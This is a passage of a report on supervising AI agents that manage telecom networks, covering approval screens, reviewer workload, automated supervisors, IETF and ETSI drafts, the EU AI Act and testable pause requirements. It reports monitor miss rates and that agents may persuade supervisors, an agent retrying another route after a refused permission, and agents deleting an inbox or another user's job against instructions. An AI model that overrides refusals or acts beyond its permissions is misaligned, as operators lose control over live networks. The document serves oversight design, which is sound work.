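Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may also have helped, but the adjusted estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens. The R7 fault also involves a chain of linked steps.

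In a study where half of all requests were unsafe, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones even with the best screen tested. Operators who see one bad plan in a hundred would probably be less alert.

### Judging the agent's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Explanations might seem like a good remedy because they give people something to evaluate.

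Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with about 100 people per version of their display. Participants decided whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% when an AI gave a recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when it also explained the recommendation.

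On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people did better with explanations when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for two answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. An R7 operator who reads a case for R9 and a case for R4 might likewise have more doubts without making a better choice.

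Explanations can help when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people looked for the right exit from a maze with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's path was highlighted, but only in the largest mazes, where tracing a path without help is hard. Written directions such as "left, up, right" made no difference. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

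A network display could similarly mark each link that a plan would overload. The maze showed people everything they needed to check the path, but the fault in the R7 plan is in a table the agent didn't read, so the display would have to calculate the load from current data, independently of the agent.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) studied a task closer to an operator's. In the study, 248 people supervised an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an old LLM, as it carried out six everyday jobs such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Three of its plans were good and three were flawed. Among people who could not edit the plans, at most 21% of any group distrusted a flawed one.

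One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step, and editing it raised the share of people who got a correct result from zero to 10–13%. But people also damaged good plans. For a task that involved setting alarms, the success rate was 95% when the assistant worked alone and 75% when people edited its plan and then let it run.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display of an agent's work and tested it on 12 people. Participants liked the display and found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the group's earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

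### How many reviews people can do

Suppose a company's 200 agents each take 30 actions an hour, which makes 6,000 actions in total. A review takes 4 minutes.

| Share of actions that need review | Reviews per hour | Minutes of work per hour | People fully occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 480 | 8 |
| 10% | 600 | 2,400 | 40 |

The company needs these people day and night. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours per employee, each position requires 4.2 employees. That makes 34 employees in the first case and 168 in the second, not counting cover for holidays and sickness.

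Eight people would also have no slack, so randomly arriving requests would pile up. By the usual queueing formula, the average wait is about 2.6 minutes with nine people and 50 seconds with ten. But a serious fault could easily overwhelm ten people. If requests increase tenfold for ten minutes, 200 arrive and the team finishes 25. The team can then handle 150 an hour while 120 new ones arrive, so the remaining 175 take almost six hours to clear.

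Four minutes may also be too short. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people took 10.8 minutes on average for tasks in which they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes for those in which they missed it. These times cover the whole task, including the repair, so they don't prove that slower review catches more faults. But if a proper review of a network change took 10.8 minutes, even the 2% case would occupy 22 people.

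Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a further difficulty. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people the hardest cases, while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them. Sending operators only the most difficult 2% of actions has this effect, so someone may have to judge a core router change at 01:55 after a year without planning one.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results give some support for this. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, although these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, two leaders of the alliance's automation project say that supervising systems of agents will change job roles in operations and that companies should start training people now. That training should include practice in network engineering as well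 as the agents' interfaces, so operators should keep planning some changes themselves.

### The authority to act

An operator who reviews and refuses a plan may still not have stopped the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study that asked software practitioners how they decide what agents may do, describes one who refused several permission requests. The agent then tried a different approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

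The same study suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. Formal authority to refuse does little if the operator has to explain a missed maintenance window to a manager but never an approval. A company can remove some of this pressure by letting any operator postpone a job without giving a reason first.

Operators also have reasons to want real authority. François and colleagues point out that people want to feel in control of automated systems when they are accountable for keeping the network running smoothly. An approval button can give operators that feeling even if they have no time to read the plan or no power to stop the actions that follow.

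### Asking people less often

Operators can reduce the load by selecting actions for review by risk. Cutting the share that needs review from 10% to 2% frees 32 of the 40 people. But nobody then reviews an action that the system wrongly rates as safe. A wrong rating of this kind led Rogers to treat a dangerous upgrade as low risk.

Standing rules are also a form of selection, but people may hesitate to commit to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one by one, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money.

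The rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. Someone had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules.

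A network company would therefore do better to use "never" where it can, such as for taking R7 and R9 out of service together. This is less flexible, because someone with authority has to change the rule to allow a legitimate exception.

Batching lets an operator review 20 similar changes in one sitting. It reduces interruptions, and the operator may spot a conflict between two changes that each looked fine alone. But urgent changes have to wait, and one bad change is easy to miss among 19 good ones. Batches should therefore contain planned work, grouped by the routers it depends on, so that all changes that rely on router R9, for example, appear together.

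An operator who reviews a whole plan gets one request for R7 instead of 12. Operators may also pay more attention to a plan, since users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, so the gap doesn't measure how well people find faults.

However, a good plan can still go wrong during execution. In the trip-planning job studied by He and colleagues, the plan was correct but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary. About 6% of results were correct when the assistant worked alone and 23% when people checked each step. In a study of 16 people, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) likewise found that those who took part in each step detected errors that a later review would have missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*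 (2026) argues for supervision during execution for the same reason.

Companies could not do this for 6,000 actions an hour, but they could for a few core router changes a night. Pausing after six links, as suggested earlier, would give the R7 operators one such check.

Automated supervisors can check every action. Anthropic's supervisor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary actions, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, 6,000 network actions an hour would produce 24 false alarms, and reviewing them would take fewer than two people.

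The same supervisor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and changes to a core router belong in that category.

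Adding a human reviewer may help less than expected. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or 5%. They caught 13.6% overall, so the testers and the automated check tended to miss the same commands. A reviewer helps more when they have information the check lacks, such as that R9 lost a link last week.

The supervisor's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Anthropic withholds the agent's own text so that the agent can't persuade the supervisor to make a bad decision. The company found that adding that text and the results of tool calls made the supervisor less accurate. OpenAI's monitor, described earlier, caught more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning. The two groups were looking for different kinds of misconduct, so a network company would have to test both arrangements on its own agents.

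A company can test how well its operators catch bad plans by adding known bad plans to the review queue and blocking them from execution. If operators catch 12 of 20 such plans in a month, their detection rate is roughly 60%. At 4 minutes per plan, the test takes 80 minutes of their time. The company should tell operators that it does this, or they may stop trusting the queue when they find out.

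### The operator audit module

Cui and colleagues propose an "operator audit module" for reviewing configurations written by an LLM agent. The operator checks that the configuration fits the aims of the work, complies with regulations and company policy, and doesn't create a security problem. If something is wrong, the operator documents it and corrects the configuration. The system then records the decision.

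The draft's appendix contains two YANG data models for this exchange. The first, for the agent's response, has no fields for the rationale or the evidence. Its only two error reasons are an unsupported task and an unsupported vendor, so an agent could not use them to report that it lacked current data on R9.

The second model, for the human audit, has fields for the task, the generated configuration, the confidence score, the operator, the operator's action, any modified configuration and the time. It has no fields for several of the draft's own requirements.

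| Requirement in the draft's text | In the audit data model |
|---|---|
| Decision to approve, reject, modify or defer | Approve, reject and modify only |
| Final executed command | Generated and modified configurations, but not what actually ran |
| Type of operation, such as an update or deletion | No field |
| Identifier of the task agent | An identifier for the task |
| Risk level | No field |

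Every field is optional, so an empty record would be valid. The model can also record only one operator's action, while R7 requires two approvals. A company could record both by replacing the single action with a list of actions, each with its operator, decision, reason, time and plan version.

These are early models in an individual draft, and Cui and colleagues present how to design a meaningful review as an open research question. But a supplier could implement both models exactly, and an investigator could still be unable to find out who gave the second approval or what the router received.

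### An approval screen for R7

Hossain and colleagues based their best-performing screen on four principles: repeat the user's request word for word, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link every claim to evidence. The opening view for the first R7 plan might contain the following.

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Take R7 out of service from 02:00 to 04:00. Keep voice delay under 30 ms." |
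| Change | Raise 12 routing metrics on R7 from 10 to 1,000, starting at 02:00. Restore them by 04:00. |
| Combined effect | 400 Gbit/s moves off R7. R9 receives 300 Gbit/s of it and has room for 165. |
| Problems with the evidence | The trial used capacity table version 14. Version 15 is current. |
| Undo | R7 restores its old metrics if it receives no confirmation within 120 seconds. |
| Deadline | The job will not start unless two people approve it by 02:00. |

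If the controller calculates the combined effect from current data, the operator can find the fault by comparing 300 with 165, even if the automatic checks failed to reject the plan.

The operator could open the link loads, the twin's full report with the result for R4, the documents the agent read and the exact NETCONF messages. The agent's stated reasoning and confidence score would also be available, but only on request. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation would make operators more likely to approve a bad plan. None of the studies above tested this order, so a company should test it with its own operators. People often don't open extra panels, so every serious warning has to be in the opening view.

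The screen needs more choices than "approve" and "reject".

- **Approve** covers this version of the plan only.
- **Return with a comment** asks the agent for a new plan.
- **Reject this method** forbids a specified approach, such as sending more traffic to R9 tonight.
- **Reject the job** forbids every agent from emptying R7 tonight by any method.
- **Defer** names the missing evidence and the person or program that has to supply it.
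- **Pass on** sends the decision to someone with more authority.

Two kinds of rejection let an operator block either one approach or the whole job, so an agent cannot respond to a refusal of the job by trying another approach. The system has to enforce both kinds of rejection outside the agent. The screen should not preselect an option, and the second approver should decide before seeing the first approver's choice. Otherwise the second approval may mostly repeat the first.

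### Commands in ordinary language

Operators can also supervise agents by typing or speaking to them. This is quick and requires no command syntax, but ordinary language leaves out a lot of detail. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

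Suppose an operator types "cancel the R7 job" at 02:00:31, after seven of the 12 changes have been made. The operator might mean the five remaining changes, all 12 including the finished ones, or the upgrade itself. If the system only asks "Cancel the R7 job?", the operator will answer yes without learning which meaning the system will act on. The system should convert the command into a structured form and ask the operator to confirm that form.

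| Field | The system's reading |
|---|---|
| Action | Cancel changes that have not started |
| Target | Distribution agent, R7 plan, links 8 to 12 |
| Finished changes | Keep links 1 to 7 as they are (assumed) |
| Upgrade | Postpone (assumed) |

When the system marks the values it assumed, the operator can see which ones to check. Here, the third row would leave R9 overloaded, so the operator would change that row to restore at least link 7. This step is even more important for spoken commands, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike.

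The assistant studied by He and colleagues used a similar card. It showed the next action with its details, and people could proceed, give written feedback or specify the action themselves in a form. They used the form 445 times and gave written feedback before an action 91 times. The study doesn't establish why people used the form more, but the difference is a good reason to offer a form alongside the conversation.

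The R7 agent changes another link every five seconds while the system waits for confirmation. The system should therefore pause the agent as soon as it receives a command that might mean "stop", and then ask the operator what to do about the changes already made. A needless pause delays planned work by a few seconds. Commands that start new work, widen an agent's permissions or delete something should wait for confirmation.

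Some commands are meant to last, such as "ask me before you send more traffic to R9". Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The structured form should therefore show where the system will enforce a lasting command. The operator can rely on the rule if the tool layer can block changes that send more traffic to R9, but has to keep watching R9 if the system can only add the sentence to the agent's prompt.

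## What standards bodies and laws require so far

A supplier has to provide the controls described so far, such as the approval screen for R7, only if a law or contract requires them. Contracts often refer to standards, and two products that follow the same standard should work together. But most documents on supervising network agents are drafts or reports, which are not binding.

### The status of ICON

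Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft. If an IETF working group adopts one, the group takes over the text and normally renames it with the prefix "draft-ietf". The IETF may later publish the draft as an RFC, a document in a permanent series, though many RFCs are not standards.

No group has adopted ICON. Wu and colleagues posted the fifth version of the requirements, numbered 04, on 16 November 2026, and the IETF's public tracker lists it as an individual draft. Its file name contains "opsawg", the abbreviation of a working group on network operations, but authors choose that part themselves to show which group they have in mind. Version 02 of the problem statement, posted the same day, is named the same way. The requirements draft will expire on 20 May 2027 unless its authors renew it. They intend it to be informational, so it would not be a standard even if it became an RFC.

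ICON's scope is also still changing. The July 2026 version of *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) covered only agents that manage networks. The November version covers autonomous agents in general and gives security agents as another example. The broader scope may win ICON more supporters, but a general standard could omit what networks need most, because most agents don't face problems such as a router left half changed.

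In the July version of the problem statement, Wu and colleagues call a new protocol the best solution, but they also promise not to choose a protocol until people have agreed on the requirements and looked for gaps in existing protocols. Waiting is easier to defend, since NETCONF can already close an agent's session and undo its unconfirmed changes.

ICON has competitors too, including two individual drafts from September. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) covers how to prove that a stop command took effect, as ICON's INT-1 does. It adds that a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that the command never arrived. *Agent Infrastructure Control Protocol* (Paxton, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a reviewer examines the exact effects of a change and the authorisation covers only those effects.

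The research-challenges document by François and colleagues is further along. A group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research arm, has reached consensus on it, and the RFC Editor is waiting for input from its authors before publishing it. But it is not a candidate for any level of internet standard. It treats explainability and human involvement as research problems that affect whether network companies will accept AI, and it imposes no duties.

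### The vote on agent protocols

The IETF has given more attention to how agents communicate. On 23 July 2026, participants at a meeting in Vienna considered whether to form a working group on the subject. The draft minutes (IETF, 2026) record eight shows of hands.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
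| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

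These votes are not binding, and the chairs took the question of scope back to a mailing list. Most people wanted a group but thought its proposed scope was wrong. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proposers, warned against confusing "correct" with "complete", so some of the 124 may have wanted additions to the scope. The last two rows show that more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the result, which is more worrying for anyone who needs working products.

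The proposed session layer would be a common way to keep track of a long exchange between several agents. It would sit below two existing protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. In the proposers' example, a traveller cancels a hotel but keeps the flight, so the cancellation has to reach every agent working on the hotel and no others. An operator who cancels links 8 to 12 on R7 needs much the same thing if the agents come from different suppliers.

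However, the proposed charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour. Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol should at least enable audit signals, so that applications could detect misuse. Naveed Ihsanullah raised a related problem with credentials that expire. For example, the R7 agent's credentials expire at 04:10, but an investigator on Monday still needs to know who was responsible for the agent. A group with this charter would therefore leave much of ICON's subject to other groups.

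### Telecommunications bodies

*Study on the Utilization of Agents in Autonomous Networks* (2026) is a report, not a standard, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It lists 51 capabilities that ETSI's framework for automated network management should have to support agents, most of them about how agents find each other, communicate and share knowledge. One is explainability to help people and agents resolve conflicts. Others cover escalation, monitoring delegated tasks, deactivating an agent and producing audit reports from security logs. None of the 51 lets a person override an agent's decision or roll back its changes. Because the report covers security and trust only briefly, it recommends that ETSI write proper specifications for auditing agents.

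ETSI's *Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agents Based Core Network* (2025), also a report, covers a more distant prospect, a mobile core network made up of agents. It lists the services such a network should offer consumers, businesses and network companies.

3GPP, the partnership that writes the main mobile network standards, has specifications for levels of autonomy and for managing networks through intents. NGMN credits these specifications with giving the industry a common vocabulary. But 3GPP appears to have defined the levels only within each part of the network, assuming that people oversee anything that crosses between parts. It is now examining agents in its studies for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

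In 2020, ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, published Recommendation Y.3173, a method for grading how intelligent a network is. The grade reflects how far systems have replaced people in tasks such as collecting and analysing data and making decisions. A high grade therefore doesn't show how easily a network company's operators could take those tasks back.

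TM Forum has written A2A-T, a version of A2A for telecommunications. A2A-T uses A2A's extension mechanism, which reduces the risk that the two will become incompatible. NGMN considers the work promising but expects some controversy over another variant. TM Forum has also begun to specify new roles for staff in autonomous networks.

NGMN's report is firmer about supervision than ETSI's. It calls for records detailed enough for audits, explanations that let engineers understand why an agent acted, and consoles from which they can step in. NGMN's board approved the report, so it has more backing than an individual draft. But NGMN doesn't set standards, and it warns readers not to design products from the document.

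### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and on deployers, who use them. A network company that builds its own agent can be both.

The main duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communications networks. Whether the R7 agent is high-risk therefore depends on whether it is a safety component.

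The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For infrastructure, its recitals, which help courts interpret the rules, describe a narrower group of systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. One example is a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. Systems used only for cybersecurity don't count.

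The R7 agent is probably outside this category, because moving traffic before an upgrade is ordinary network operation. The argument for including it is that a bad routing change can endanger people by cutting off emergency calls, as the Rogers outage did. That argument would be stronger for an agent whose purpose is to keep emergency calls working during a fault. A company should decide this separately for each agent and record its reasons.

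If an agent is high-risk, the Act requires the following.

- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specifically require an agent's reasoning text, so a log of inputs, metric changes and approvals might be enough.
- **Transparency.** Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's limitations and the measures for human oversight.
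- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. They must also be able to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. Deployers must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The transparency duty is a weak form of explainability. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that affect them, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure, so a customer who lost service because of an agent could not use it to find out why.

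The oversight duty requires that an agent halt in a safe state, which is stricter than requiring only that it halt. If an operator stopped the R7 agent after seven links and R9 kept dropping packets, the agent would have halted, but the state would hardly be safe.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses that the Act lists by purpose, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already in service by the relevant date generally comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, which might include replacing an agent's LLM.

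The Act leaves most technical detail to standards. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO and IEC have been working on separate documents about human oversight (42105) and the logging of AI systems (24970). In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, which supports voluntary standards and research on agents' security and identity. None of this work is specific to networks, so even a finished standard would probably not define a safe state for a router with seven of its 12 metrics raised.

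### Contradictions and gaps

The table compares the sources with the most to contribute on supervision.

| Source | Standing | Explanation | Records | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (ICON) | Individual drafts | Reasoning, confidence and evidence, as part of observability | Complete trajectories, with protection against tampering | Pause, stop, rollback and correction |
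| ETSI (agents study) | Report, not binding | One capability, for resolving conflicts | Audit reports from security logs | Escalation and deactivation, but no override or rollback |
| NGMN | Industry report, not binding | Engineers should understand why an agent acted | Logs and traces for audits | Override, fallback modes and an orderly kill switch |
| EU AI Act | Law, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Deployers can interpret the output | Automatic event logs | Reverse the output, or stop in a safe state |

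ICON and NGMN differ on what a stop command should do. ICON requires an immediate stop, with or without rollback. NGMN wants a kill switch to start an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves the logs. Leaving that shutdown to a misbehaving agent is risky. A supplier could satisfy both requirements by cutting the agent off at once and having separate software restore the network.

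ETSI and ICON also differ on how to supervise agents. ETSI wants agents to detect and correct their own departures from their intents, while ICON puts supervision in a separate layer. A network can use both, but self-checking would not have helped on R7, because the agent believed that R9 had enough capacity and so would have found nothing to correct.

ETSI also wants agents to pass on trained models, past experiences and learned routines to each other. This conflicts with the certification of agents that NGMN hopes for because, as NGMN points out, an agent that passed a test may no longer pass it after learning something new. An agent could therefore change after a company approves it, even without an update from the supplier. Until someone resolves this, a company would be wise to treat any learned change as a new version and test it again.

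The sources disagree about whether human involvement is a problem or a safeguard. François and colleagues say it causes bottlenecks, expense and errors that AI could reduce, while ICON gives people the highest authority.

None of the three telecommunications documents requires a supplier to test whether operators understand an agent's explanations. NGMN comes closest because it aims for engineers' understanding, but it doesn't define how to measure it. NGMN also lists the auditability and explainability of agents' decisions among the apparent gaps in current standards.

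ICON has a security gap because its stop command works whatever state an agent is in. An attacker who stole the right credentials could halt many agents halfway through their changes, so it is hard to accept Wu and colleagues' claim that their requirements introduce no additional vulnerabilities. The draft calls for authentication, but a network company would also have to limit how many agents one command can stop.

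### Standardise now or wait

The main argument for a common standard is that large networks contain equipment and software from several suppliers. Suppose a company has agents from four suppliers and three systems that supervise them, one each for records, limits and emergency stops. If every product has its own interface, the company needs 4 × 3 = 12 connections. With a common interface, each product needs only one connection, for a total of seven. With ten suppliers and five supervisory systems, the figures are 50 and 15. Without a common interface, the company must also retest connections whenever a supplier changes its interface, and it may discover only in an emergency that a stop command fails on one supplier's agent.

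Agents can also depend on several suppliers. Wu and colleagues' problem statement describes chains in which separate companies provide the LLM, servers, agent framework and tools. They argue that this makes it difficult for network companies to enforce accountability, either technically or by contract. A shared record format would at least let an investigator trace a fault from one supplier's software to the next.

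Suppliers may fear that a standard would make their products interchangeable. NGMN argues that they could still compete on their models, expertise and results, and that common interfaces would create a larger market.

The argument for waiting is that the technology changes faster than standards do. When the proposers argued for a session layer at the July meeting, Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove sessions. ETSI considers the long standards cycle a weakness of current networks because new uses have to wait for new specifications. Agents were supposed to avoid that delay, but a detailed standard for them could bring it back.

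Several people in Vienna also doubted that anyone knew enough to write one. According to the IETF minutes, Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until others had produced a proof of concept and then deciding which gaps to fill. Grace Rachmany thought that what the proposers called fragmentation might be early experimentation. She also asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind MCP and A2A, which already manage sessions on a large scale, would rebuild their work on a new IETF layer.

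Waiting also has disadvantages, because companies are already putting agents into service, and each private interface they accept will be harder to replace later. The European duties are due to apply in a year, which leaves little time to agree on a standard and build products that follow it.

Brian Trammell suggested a way between the two positions at the meeting when he asked for the smallest set of basic functions that would make the new kind of communication work. For supervision, the best candidates are those that don't depend on how an agent reasons: a lasting identifier for the agent and its owner, a common number for each plan, and a stop command whose reply reports the state of the network before and after. These would still be useful if suppliers replaced every LLM. A standard format for explanations should wait, because there is still no good evidence of which explanations help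 operators catch a bad plan.

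## Writing requirements that can be tested

A network company can compare suppliers' products only if a requirement defines what to measure and how. For example, a stop command whose reply reports the state of the network would be worth standardising early, but "the agent must stop promptly" would specify it poorly. One supplier might measure the time from when the operator presses the button and another from when the agent reads the message, and both could claim to comply.

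### From a need to a conformance test

A need usually becomes a testable standard in five steps, shown here for the R7 agent.

| Step | What it contains | Pausing the R7 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | A situation and what someone needs in it | R9 drops packets after seven of 12 changes, and the operator has to prevent the other five |
| Requirement | What a product has to achieve, whatever its design | After a pause, the agent's changes stop reaching R7 within a set time |
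| Information model | The facts that systems have to exchange | The agent, the plan, who ordered the pause, and the state of R7 before and after |
| Protocol | The exact messages and their order | A pause message in a fixed format, and the reply to it |
| Conformance test | A procedure that shows whether a product complies | Pause the agent while it is changing a test router, then read the router's log |

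ICON covers the first two steps, but a requirement can get lost in the later ones. In the draft by Cui and colleagues, for example, the text requires a risk level in the audit record, but the YANG model omits it. A test written from the YANG model would pass a product that breaks the requirement. To prevent this, each field and test should cite the number of the requirement it serves. Engineers can then search for requirements that no field or test cites.

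Writing requirements and designing a solution can overlap. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF standards, does not require working groups to publish their requirements documents as RFCs, or to wait for them before starting on a solution, unless their charter says so (*Support Documents in IETF Working Groups*, 2023). A group could therefore draft a pause message now, which would probably reveal the vague parts of ICON's text sooner.

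*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, describes two levels of standard. A specification can usually become a Proposed Standard without a working product. It can become an Internet Standard only after several independent parties have built it and tested that their products work together. The IESG may ask for such experience earlier if a specification could significantly affect operations, and a command that halts agents on core routers would be a strong case for that. Otherwise, the command could be published in an RFC before anyone has tried it.

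### Requirement words in ICON

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines a few words that have fixed meanings in IETF documents. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD permits an exception for a good reason, once the implementer has weighed the consequences. MAY marks something optional, and products with and without it still have to work together. These definitions are part of a document series called BCP 14.

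*Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) limits the RFC 2119 definitions to words in capitals, so a lower-case "must" has its normal English meaning. Text can also be binding without these words. Guidance from the IESG (2025) gives the example "The client sends a CR and LF after a command", which is a plain statement but still a requirement.

ICON's requirements, in version 04, mix the two styles.

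| Group | At least one key word in capitals | Lower case only |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | None | OBS-1 to OBS-10 |
| Control | CTL-6 to CTL-8, CTL-10 to CTL-16 | CTL-1 to CTL-5, CTL-9, CTL-17 |
| Intervention | INT-1, INT-2, INT-4 | INT-3 |

A supplier that promises "every MUST in ICON" in a contract has to provide an emergency stop that works outside the agent's usual connections, because INT-1 states that requirement with a capitalised "MUST". The supplier could argue that it doesn't have to provide trajectory records, limit the blast radius or confirm that a stop took effect, because "must" is in lower case in those requirements. The customer could reply that "must" is binding in ordinary English too, and neither side would want that dispute after an outage.

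The capitals seem to reflect uneven editing more than a ranking by importance. They appear in CTL-12, which covers notifying an agent that its instruction has been overruled, but not in CTL-2, which limits how much of the network an action may affect. Bradner reserves the key words for what products need to work together, or for limiting behaviour that could cause harm. By that standard, CTL-2 is among the requirements in the document that most deserve a MUST.

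SHOULD causes a different problem in INT-2. Wu and colleagues make "multiple granularities" of rollback a MUST, but say only that these SHOULD include the workflow, task and context levels. A supplier could offer two levels of its own choosing, such as a single setting and a single device, and still satisfy the MUST. The IESG asks writers to explain what happens if someone ignores a SHOULD. Here, the explanation might be that without the task level, an operator has to find and reverse every change by hand.

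A capitalized MUST doesn't make a requirement testable either. Under CTL-13, agents MUST verify that a configuration strictly aligns with the intent, but an engineer can't write a pass-or-fail test for this without a definition of alignment. By contrast, an engineer can quickly test the YANG validation that Cui and colleagues require by submitting an invalid configuration and checking that it doesn't reach the approval queue.

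### A template

A testable requirement needs five parts. The example is a rewrite of INT-1, with an invented time limit.

| Part | What it specifies | Pausing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The component that has to act | The enforcement point, which all of the agent's changes pass through |
| Condition | The circumstances | It has received an authenticated pause for a named agent, and the model process may have hung |
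| Observable result | What someone outside the component can see | It rejects all new writes from that agent and reports the state before and after |
| Threshold | How fast, how many or how often | Within 2 seconds, with fewer than 0.1% of pauses failing |
| Test method | How to create the condition and measure the result | Freeze the model, send writes with the agent's credentials, order a pause and read the router's log |

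ICON's requirements most often omit the actor. Most have "the framework" as their subject, which could mean the agent, the tool layer, the supervisory plane or all of them. If a company buys these three parts from different suppliers and a stop fails, each supplier can say that the requirement applied to another.

The result should describe an effect rather than a design. Bradner warns against using the key words to impose a method that products don't need in order to work together. Here the tool layer, the controller or the router might enforce the requirement, and the test is the same for all three.

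### Testing a pause

The full requirement might read: "After receiving an authenticated pause, the enforcement point MUST reject all new writes from the named agent within 2 seconds, even if the model process has hung, and MUST report the state before and after."

The test needs a source of writes other than the agent. An agent whose model has hung may send none, and an enforcement point that did nothing would then pass.

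1. An engineer starts the R7 job on a test router and freezes the model process after the third change.
2. A test program sends ten harmless writes a second with the agent's credentials, as a task agent working through an approved list might.
3. The supervisory plane sends the pause, and a recorder on the enforcement point's network connection notes when it arrives.
4. The engineer looks in the router's log for the last write it accepted from the agent. The product fails if that write came more than 2 seconds after the pause arrived.
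5. The engineer compares the report with the router's actual configuration.

The test should also check that a pause without valid credentials has no effect and that other agents can keep working. A confirming commit has to count as a write, or a paused agent could still prevent the router from reverting.

The 2 seconds start when the pause command reaches the enforcement point, because its supplier can't control how long the command takes to get there. The company has to measure that delay separately and add it to the 2 seconds.

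On R7, where the agent changes a link every 5 seconds, at most one more change can get through in 2 seconds. A faster agent could do much more damage, because even under a limit of 15 changes a minute, all 15 could arrive within those 2 seconds. The company therefore also needs a limit per second.

A paused agent can't undo its own work, because the enforcement point rejects its rollback writes too. The supervisory plane therefore needs separate credentials for rollback, which must be tested separately.

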